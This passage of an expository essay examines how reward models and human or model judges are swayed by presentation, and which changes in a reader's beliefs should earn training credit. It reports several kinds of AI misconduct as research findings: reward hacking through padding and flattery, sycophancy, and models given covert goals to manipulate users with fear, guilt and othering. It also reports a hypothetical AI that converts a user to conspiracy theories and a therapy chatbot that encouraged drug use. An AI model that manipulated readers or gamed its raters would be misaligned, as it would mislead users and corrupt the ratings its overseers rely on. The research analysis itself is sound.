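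On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models can pick the better of two answers, the method's best version scored 87.84%, compared with 81.22% for ordinary training and 82.54% for a rival method. On a second test, which rewords answers without changing their meaning, it beat the rival on 21 of 23 kinds of rewording. The gains were largest on safety questions. On the harder chat questions, two versions built on one of the base models did slightly worse than the rival.

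He and colleagues used their explanations for a similar purpose. From 50 pairs of answers they identified six features that raised a reward model's score without seeming to improve the answer, including padding, grander wording and repeating the user's own details. They added these features to answers people had rejected and trained reward models to keep preferring the better answer. On a benchmark of such exploits, two of the three models improved by about 8 percentage points, and the third, which started out better, improved by 1. Training on the same amount of ordinary data produced smaller gains of 0.6 to 6 points. The models' general judging ability changed by less than 2 points either way.

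Other proposals keep the same scorer but change its task. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) describes a small add-on for model judges that assess research ideas. For example, it detects when a text is wordy and instructs the judge not to reward wordiness. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that raters preferred answers with factual errors to answers that were too short or ungrammatical, and proposed scoring each quality separately. Separate scoring made model judges better at assessing factual accuracy but did not significantly improve crowd workers' ratings, so asking people to judge claims and presentation separately may not be enough.

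### Bias inside a model judge

When the evaluator is a model, researchers can look inside it for the effect of presentation. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, edited the internal activity of 41 model judges while the judges were comparing answers. They found that 82% of the biased effect they studied was indirect, meaning that when one internal component pushes the verdict in a biased direction, most of its influence passes through later components instead of going straight to the output. The experiment did not measure how much of an answer's score comes from presentation.

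A common method for finding the source of a bias credits each component only with its direct contribution to the output, so it misses most of the component's influence. The method's ranking of components correlated at only 0.31 with the ranking that Mukherjee and Sitaram obtained by disabling components and observing the effect on the verdict.

Changing the judges' internals also reduced some biases. Disabling a few components cut their preference for answers in a particular position by 33% to 54%, while disabling random ones cut it by about 3%. Erasing the internal signal for length took the length bias from 0.41 to −0.11. But the judges then agreed with people no more often than before, so removing a judge's length bias doesn't by itself make it better at recognising good answers.

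A judge's internal activity may still contain information about merit that its verdicts don't reflect. On a test where the better-looking answer is always the worse one, the verdicts of 50 judges matched human labels 45.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A small classifier using the same judges' internal activity was right 84.6% of the time. Part of that accuracy came from a shortcut, because choosing the shorter answer is right 80% of the time on that test. After Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the classifier was still right 68.6% of the time, compared with 50.7% for one trained on shuffled labels.

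This advantage disappeared when judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric, as the woman does. With no second answer to compare, length and position could not influence a choice between two. The finding comes from two benchmarks in Indian languages, and a reader scoring one answer may still be swayed by good presentation.

### When presentation helps a reader see merit

These methods all treat at least some of the presentation as something that should not count. But suppose the strong answer about the bank sets out the figures in order, then works through what would happen if a tenth of the loans failed. The woman follows the argument and sees that it is sound, though she might not have followed the same claims in a jumble. The order and the worked example raised her mark by helping her judge the merit correctly, so here presentation acts along the merit route, and the condition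 behind separable effects fails.

An experiment can test for this, because the condition concerns the woman's judgment as well as her mark. If presentation affects only her mood and patience, readers of the plain and polished versions should end up with the same beliefs about the claims. The developer can ask them which claims they accept and how sure they are. If the answers differ between versions, presentation is affecting the merit route.

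That doesn't establish whether it is helping or misleading them. For this the developer needs both strong and weak claims. Suppose a clear layout gives different marks from the polish in the first example:

| | Plain | Polished | Clearly laid out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak claims | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Strong claims | 7 | 8 | 9 |

Polish narrows the gap between strong and weak claims from 3 points to 2. A clear layout widens it to 6, because readers can see that the strong argument holds and the weak one doesn't. The interaction, which is the change in the gap, is −1 for polish and 3 for the clear layout (9 − 7 − 3 + 4). A developer could reasonably let the layout count toward the score and exclude the polish, even though both raise the mark of a strong answer.

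The test isn't conclusive. Marks stop at 10, so any feature that helps every answer will seem to help strong ones less. Readers may also be right to give credit for clarity itself, as when a marking guide awards points for it. And the developer has to know which claims are strong, which is easy when the answer can be checked but hard for the questions where a human reader's judgment matters most.

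A regression that corrects the score for length would deduct points for the worked example because it makes the answer longer, and training on the corrected score would then discourage worked examples. He and colleagues found the same ambiguity when they summarised what one reward model scored highly. The list included direct answers and explanations in ordered steps, which they regard as real quality, and a friendly, validating tone, which they suspect encourages sycophancy.

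### When a change of style changes the claims

Srivastava and colleagues observe that paraphrasing an answer can inadvertently change its substance, which is one reason they prefer to pair answers with unrelated questions.

In one of He and colleagues' own examples, a user asks what accuracy to expect from an updated model, and the original answer is around 70%. A rewrite meant only to make the answer sound more credible adds that the figure is 80–90% certain to be close, a new claim that nothing in the question supports. Another rewrite changes "can expect" to "should expect", which they class as assertive wording, though a reader could take it as a stronger prediction. In the bank's case, changing "the reserves will cover the losses" to "the reserves will probably cover the losses" softens the tone but also changes the most important claim in the answer.

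Robins and colleagues describe a way to check whether a split leaves anything out. In the cigarette case, a trial can include both ordinary cigarettes and cigarettes reassembled from the two parts. If people who smoke the reassembled ones fare differently, the parts left something out. A developer can likewise split an answer into a list of claims and a style, have a model recombine them, and compare the scores of the rebuilt and original answers. A difference means the split lost something that matters to readers, such as emphasis, hedging or the order of an argument. Equal scores are weaker evidence that nothing was lost, since two losses might cancel out.

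The developer could have a second model put every answer into the same plain format before the woman reads it. She would then mark only what remains after the rewriting, so headings and flattery would not raise the first model's score. Clear explanation would not raise it either, so the developer would have to reward clarity separately, for example by testing what readers understood. The developer would also have to check the second model's rewriting, because it might fix a bad argument while reformatting it, and the first model would then get credit for the fix.

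Rewriting an answer in a plain format also keeps any false claims in it, so a faithful rewriter would have passed the Old Bailey prosecutors' invented exhibits on to the juror.

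## Which changes of belief are legitimate

Reducing an answer to its claims doesn't settle which of their effects on the woman should count. True claims can frighten her, mislead her through what they omit, or change what she cares about, and any of these can raise her mark. Four versions of the answer about her bank show the difficulty:

- Warning: the bank really is in danger, and her savings exceed what deposit insurance covers. The answer tells her so and adds a true story about a couple who lost their savings when another bank failed. The story frightens her.
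- Selection: every figure in the answer is true and alarming. The answer leaves out the reserves, which would probably cover the losses.
- Compliment: the answer is correct, and it ends by praising her for being careful enough to ask.
- Argument: she planned to withdraw everything at the first sign of trouble. The answer argues soundly that a bank run would ruin local firms, and she comes to care about them. Before reading it, she would have thought half the answer beside the point.

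Suppose each version earns a 9. The developer needs a rule for how much of each score to reinforce, and philosophers and AI researchers have proposed four such rules.

### No gain from changing a mind

The strictest rule is that no system should score better for changing what a person believes or wants. It appeals mainly because nobody has to decide which changes are good. Farquhar and colleagues gave that reason for removing a recommender's incentive to shape political views, though they applied it to delicate variables, not to beliefs in general. The rule also covers kinds of manipulation nobody has thought of yet, because it removes the reward for all of them.

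In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied two versions of this rule for systems that act over many steps. They describe a person by a cognitive state, which includes any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how she rates the system's actions. One version rates the system by the states she would have passed through without it. That removes the direct reward for changing her, but the system may change her anyway. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek most wants to be a poet, although poetry wouldn't make him happy. Left alone, he never pursues it. An assistant rated by the preferences he would have had without it talks him into becoming a poet, and he ends up hating the life.

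The other version forbids any behaviour that would change the course of her states. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, this leaves the system nothing to do. Both versions also prevent the system from helping people think better than they would have alone, which is the main purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot.

A model that answers questions is in the same position as the tutor. If the developer holds all the woman's beliefs fixed, every answer gets the same score, so a true warning about her savings scores no higher than a blank answer.

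### Reasons that a reader can examine

A more common view is that some ways of changing a mind are acceptable and others aren't. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define rational persuasion as offering people reasons they can evaluate, and manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions, in a way the person doesn't notice and couldn't easily discover. People can usually take the influences on them into account when they make up their minds. A hidden influence denies them that chance, so they end up acting for reasons they can't recognise.

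A developer could test this by having one reader mark the answer as it stands and another mark it with a note explaining the purpose of each part, for instance that the praise at the end tends to raise marks. With the note, a good reason should affect the mark as much as before, but the praise should affect it much less.

But some manipulation is open, as when a teenager nags for a phone or a friend sulks. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) instead defines manipulation by its intended effect. Beliefs, desires and emotions each have ideals, and manipulating somebody means trying to make theirs fall short. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something less relevant than what it neglects. This account fits the bank cases well, because invented figures, exaggerated fear and a lopsided selection of facts each make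 a depositor's beliefs, emotions or attention fall short. But applying it requires knowing how frightened a depositor ought to be.

Philosophers disagree about whether manipulators must regard the belief or emotion they induce as faulty, or whether it must actually be faulty. The second view suits language models better, because training can favour a misleading answer whether or not the model has any opinion about it.

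Developers already use versions of the rule. The list of values in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a paper on training models, allows influence only through evidence, demonstration and well-reasoned argument. El-Sayed and colleagues, whose 2024 framework underlies Google DeepMind's tests, treat manipulation as persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy.

One objection is that rational persuasion leaves out too many legitimate kinds of influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), also by Noggle, gives the example of graphic pictures of what smoking does, which needn't be manipulative even if they tell smokers nothing new. Somebody who appeals to the Golden Rule asks the listener to imagine how an action would feel, and somebody who dresses up for an interview gives the interviewer little real evidence. A rule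 that permitted only rational persuasion would forbid all three. If the rule's defenders reply that some emotional appeals are rational, they have to explain which ones, which was the original question.

Calling an influence manipulative doesn't settle what to do about it either. Susser and colleagues accept that a greater benefit can justify manipulation. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to them, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so experiments must determine whether manipulative technology deprives people of autonomy. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, expect limits on manipulation to curtail useful applications in education, emotional support and commerce, because training and regulation can't target manipulation precisely.

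### Counting manipulative cues

Google DeepMind's experiments show how hard it is to apply the rule by looking for forbidden techniques. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave their view on a policy, an investment or a food supplement, then either talked to Gemini 3 Pro or read cards that favoured one side, and gave their view again.

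In both chat conditions, the model's covert goal was to move the participant towards one side. The researchers also instructed it to use manipulative cues in the explicit condition, and not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant in the other. They looked for eight cues from El-Sayed and colleagues' list, such as appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, and "othering and maligning", which means turning people against some group.

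A second model searched the public-policy conversations and found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses in the explicit condition and 8.8% in the other. The 8.8% isn't the rate for ordinary use, because the model that wrote those responses also had a hidden goal.

Using more cues did not reliably change more people's minds. On public policy, both versions of the model had more effect than the cards but didn't differ significantly from each other. In finance, the explicit version strengthened people's existing views more often. In health, the version without instructions to manipulate strengthened existing views less often than the cards did. Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so an estimate from one country may not hold in another.

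Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in belief, while othering and making participants doubt their surroundings were correlated with more. The researchers didn't correct these correlations for the number of comparisons, and the model may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting. If the correlations reflect real effects, training a model to persuade would discourage appeals to fear and reinforce othering. A count that treats all eight cues alike would miss this difference.

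Lists of forbidden techniques also differ. Google DeepMind counts appeals to fear as manipulative, whereas Wei and colleagues classed them as acceptable when they audited their Old Bailey prosecutors. Whether a true and frightening warning counts as manipulative therefore depends on which list is used.

Akbulut and colleagues measure attempts to get around someone's reasoning separately from the results because they regard both as harmful. In their view, such an attempt wrongs the person even if it fails. A developer who trains on scores would also need both measurements, because belief change alone doesn't show whether reasons or tricks caused it, and the cue count shows little about which tricks work.

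### What a fair process would have produced

Instead of sorting techniques, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, judge an AI's influence by comparing it with a process that people already regard as fair. Their standard is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. The organisers poll a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and poll them again after they have discussed the issues in small groups and questioned experts who disagree.

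Hewitt and colleagues see an initial case for accepting an AI's influence if it moves opinions as deliberative polls do. People need to agree only that the process is fair, not on which way opinion should move. Participants in the polls also learn facts, hear from opponents and change their minds mainly for reasons they recognise and endorse.

Hewitt and colleagues tested this with 4,088 Americans. Three quarters of them discussed policy proposals with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, while a control group talked to a model about travel. The 65 proposals came from four polls held between 2019 and 2023. Participants who discussed policy sent an average of 6.6 messages, so the results come from conversations rather than single answers.

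Average opinion on each proposal tended to move in the same direction as it had in the polls. The association was significant for proposals on US politics (p = 0.02) and on AI chatbots (p = 0.01). The control group showed no such association, so discussing the issue seems to have mattered, not just contact with a chatbot.

The standard deviation of opinions, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose by about 0.1 after the conversations, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the polls. The increase was statistically significant, but its difference from the control group fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). The polls had also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, while the conversations left it about the same. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may tell users what they want to hear more than human opponents do, but they didn't test this.

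Participants rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most qualities, including how accurate and compelling it seemed, but all six models changed opinions in much the same way. The ratings were therefore a poor guide to how the models changed opinions.

Hewitt and colleagues warn against using the benchmark as a training target. It compares only where opinions end up, and a model might reach the same place by a very different path. Training on it would reward flattery as much as argument whenever flattery moved opinions in the expected direction. The fairness of the process is also questionable. Somebody has to choose the briefing materials, the ideal comes from Western liberal democracy, and old polls go out of date, which is why Hewitt and colleagues excluded immigration. A model might even inform people better than a poll would and get a lower score as a result.

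Nobody has held a deliberative poll about the woman's bank. The developer could imitate one by giving several readers the answer and balanced material, then letting them question two experts who disagree. That would cost far too much for every training answer, but it might work for a small sample.

### What a later or better-informed self would endorse

The woman could also judge the change herself, after she has lived with it or learned more. People's views of what was good for them often improve with time, so hindsight seems a better guide than a first reaction. Carroll and colleagues call the corresponding training goal "final reward", because the person as she is at the end rates everything that came before. They see the standard method of training language models on human ratings as similar, since raters judge an answer after it has affected them, as the woman does when she gives her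 mark on Friday.

The weakness is that the system may have shaped the person who does the rating. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Bob doesn't want his AI system to show him conspiracy theories, and he would rate the first one at −100. If it converts him, he will rate each later one at 100. When the system's score is the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, converting him yields a total of zero after two steps and 100 after three, so the system converts him if it has at least three steps. When Bob's final views determine the rating, the system converts him even if it has only one step.

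Bob approves of the change after his conversion, but he would have been appalled by it before. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no way of acting is best by the standards of every state the person could reach. They also show that we can't resolve the ambiguity from the numbers, because the same figures would fit a man who dreads his first swimming lesson and then comes to love the water. Few people would object to a system that got him into the pool.

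They compared eight possible objectives:

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Pays for making her easier to please |
| Final | The person at the end | Ignores what she thought before the influence |
| Initial | The person at the start | Locks in her starting views |
| Natural shifts | The person she would have become without the system | Gives up on doing better than that, and may still push her elsewhere |
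| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, with her course left unaltered | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic | The person now, with later effects ignored | Rewards clickbait and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged | One state that the designers consider correct | Designers must choose it, and the system may still push her away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every state she could reach | Often allows only inaction |

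For a single answer, which is only one step, Carroll and colleagues' formulas for the real-time, initial, natural-shifts, constrained and myopic objectives are equivalent. They all rate the answer by the reader's state before it affected her. That leaves four possible judges: the reader before the answer, the reader after it, an ideal version of her, and all her possible versions together.

In the case of the mistaken marking guide, the woman as she was before reading the answer would still demand an exact figure despite the sound argument against it. After reading the answer, she would forgive missing sources if a bad argument had persuaded her that sources don't matter. An ideal version of her, with full information and no biases, would avoid both mistakes. Carroll and colleagues link this option to Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, roughly that AI should serve what people would want if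 they knew more and thought better. But somebody has to decide what the ideal version values, and the real woman may never be able to become that version.

Carroll and colleagues' proposal, ParetoUD, allows a way of acting only if every reachable version of the person finds it at least as good as having no system. It then removes any allowed option if another is better for some versions and no worse for the rest. This protects Bob, because his original self would rather have no system than one that leads him to conspiracy theories. It protects less against flattery, because both before and after reading, the woman would prefer a correct answer with a compliment to no answer, so the rule can allow the compliment.

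They conclude that designers must choose between building systems that may often do nothing and making difficult judgments about which influence is acceptable. They are cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

### The four cases under each rule

| | No gain | Rational persuasion | Fair process | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | No credit | Credit if the fear fits the danger | Credit if well-informed people would also be alarmed | Credit if she is later glad of it |
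| Selection | No credit | No credit, because it misdirects her attention | No credit, unless balanced material leads to the same view | Credit until she learns about the reserves |
| Compliment | No credit, even for the correct answer | Credit for the answer only | Credit for the answer only | Possibly credit for both |
| Argument | No credit | Credit if it is sound | Credit if the process would have raised it | Credit from the woman it changed, but perhaps not from her earlier self |

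The table simplifies the warning. If any non-rational influence is manipulation, the couple's story disqualifies the answer, no matter how real the danger is. On Noggle's view, the story is acceptable if she ends up as worried as she should be. Judgments made in hindsight also depend on luck. If the bank survives, she may resent a warning that was reasonable on Monday, so a fair later judge would have to consider only what the model could have known then.

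The selection passes a simple test of rational persuasion because she can check every figure in it, but she can't examine what it omits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises the same concern about nutrition labels, which are accurate but may steer people towards health and away from taste. Every answer leaves something out, so the rule needs a standard for which omissions matter. One standard would be whether the missing fact changes the reader's conclusion. The developer can test this by showing her the reserves after she has marked the answer and asking whether she still believes the bank is in trouble.

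A sincere compliment to the reader, such as praise for being careful enough to ask, may not be manipulative, because it is open and may be true. But it isn't evidence that the answer is good. Whether an influence wrongs the reader is therefore a separate question from whether it should earn points, and a developer can withhold the points without accusing the model of wrongdoing.

The rules differ most in how they treat the argument. Only the persuasion rule depends on how good the argument is. The fair-process rule would give no credit to a good argument that neither the experts nor the other citizens would have thought of. The result of the endorsement rule depends on whether the version of her who gives the verdict has heard the argument.

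### One path, two universities

Fairness researchers have faced a similar problem. In the 1970s, graduate programmes at the University of California, Berkeley, admitted a higher share of male applicants than female applicants. The records in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018), by Silvia Chiappa, cover 4,526 applicants. The difference arose because women tended to apply to departments that admitted fewer people. In a causal graph, this is the path sex → department → admission.

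Judea Pearl, a pioneer of causal graphs, argued that the university was therefore not discriminating. As Everitt and colleagues point out in their paper on agent incentives, this assumes that the university used the choice of department only to fit the right number of students into each one. They imagine another university that lowers admission rates in the departments women prefer because it wants fewer women. Its graph has the same path from sex to admission, but the path is unfair.

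Chiappa's method requires someone to label each path fair or unfair, and then makes predictions that ignore the unfair ones. To test it, she altered the Berkeley data so that being a woman directly lowered an applicant's chances. She labelled that direct path unfair, and her method predicted admissions with 67.1% accuracy, close to the 67.9% she was aiming for. So the method can work well when the labels are right, but it cannot supply them. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) reports that the fairness papers that use Berkeley to motivate such methods assume that only the direct effect of sex is unfair. It adds that no known earlier work settles whether Berkeley was fair if unobserved factors also played a part.

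An answer can change a reader's standards by changing her beliefs. This route has the same ambiguity, since sound arguments about the marking guide and plausible but flawed ones can both change her standards this way.

Everitt and colleagues suggest looking at observation incentives. An agent has an observation incentive for a variable if learning it before the decision could raise the agent's best possible score. The university that only fills places gains nothing from learning an applicant's sex, while the one that wants fewer women may gain from it. The idea is more useful for AI because developers know what they are training a model to do, whereas an outsider may not know what a university wants.

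In the bank case, the developer could check whether the model would score higher if it knew that the woman was frightened or lonely. The therapy chatbot that encouraged drug use only in receptive users benefited from this kind of knowledge. But a good adviser also explains things differently to a frightened client. The check can flag answers for review, but someone still has to judge how the model used the information.

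### If every belief route is excluded

If every route through a reader's beliefs is illegitimate, developers can't use the score she gives to train the model to inform her. They could train only on what a machine can check, as with the counterfactual oracle. This would remove the model's incentive to mislead her, but also any incentive to write answers she can understand.

Each of the four positions supports a narrower rule that avoids this result. The no-gain rule works if it covers only things like her sympathies and her stake in the outcome, and lets her beliefs about the bank and the answer's reasoning affect the score. If it also covered her standards, the problem of the mistaken marking guide would return.

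The persuasion rule would count a change of belief when it rests on claims that somebody has checked and persists after the reader learns what the answer left out and how it tried to affect her. Of the four rules, this one comes closest to separating informing from misleading. It would credit the warning and the sound argument, but not the selection or the compliment. It is also the most demanding, because the checker must be able to recognise a bad argument that has convinced the reader.

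The fair-process rule is more useful for auditing a trained model than for scoring its answers. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences from the polls one at a time, because the model may sometimes be the better guide. They would be especially concerned about differences that benefit the company that made the model.

The endorsement rule supports collecting marks after readers have heard the best objections and seen what happened, rather than right after they read the answer. It also needs a second judge whom the answer hasn't influenced, so that a model can't earn approval by turning the judge into someone who approves. If the two judges disagree, as Bob's two selves do, a cautious developer can leave that answer out of training.

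A developer could combine these narrower rules by holding the reader's sympathies fixed, checking claims and omissions separately, and using delayed marks or a panel to audit a sample. Someone would still have to judge whether an argument that changes her values is sound. On difficult questions, the developer may have nobody who can judge this more reliably than she can.
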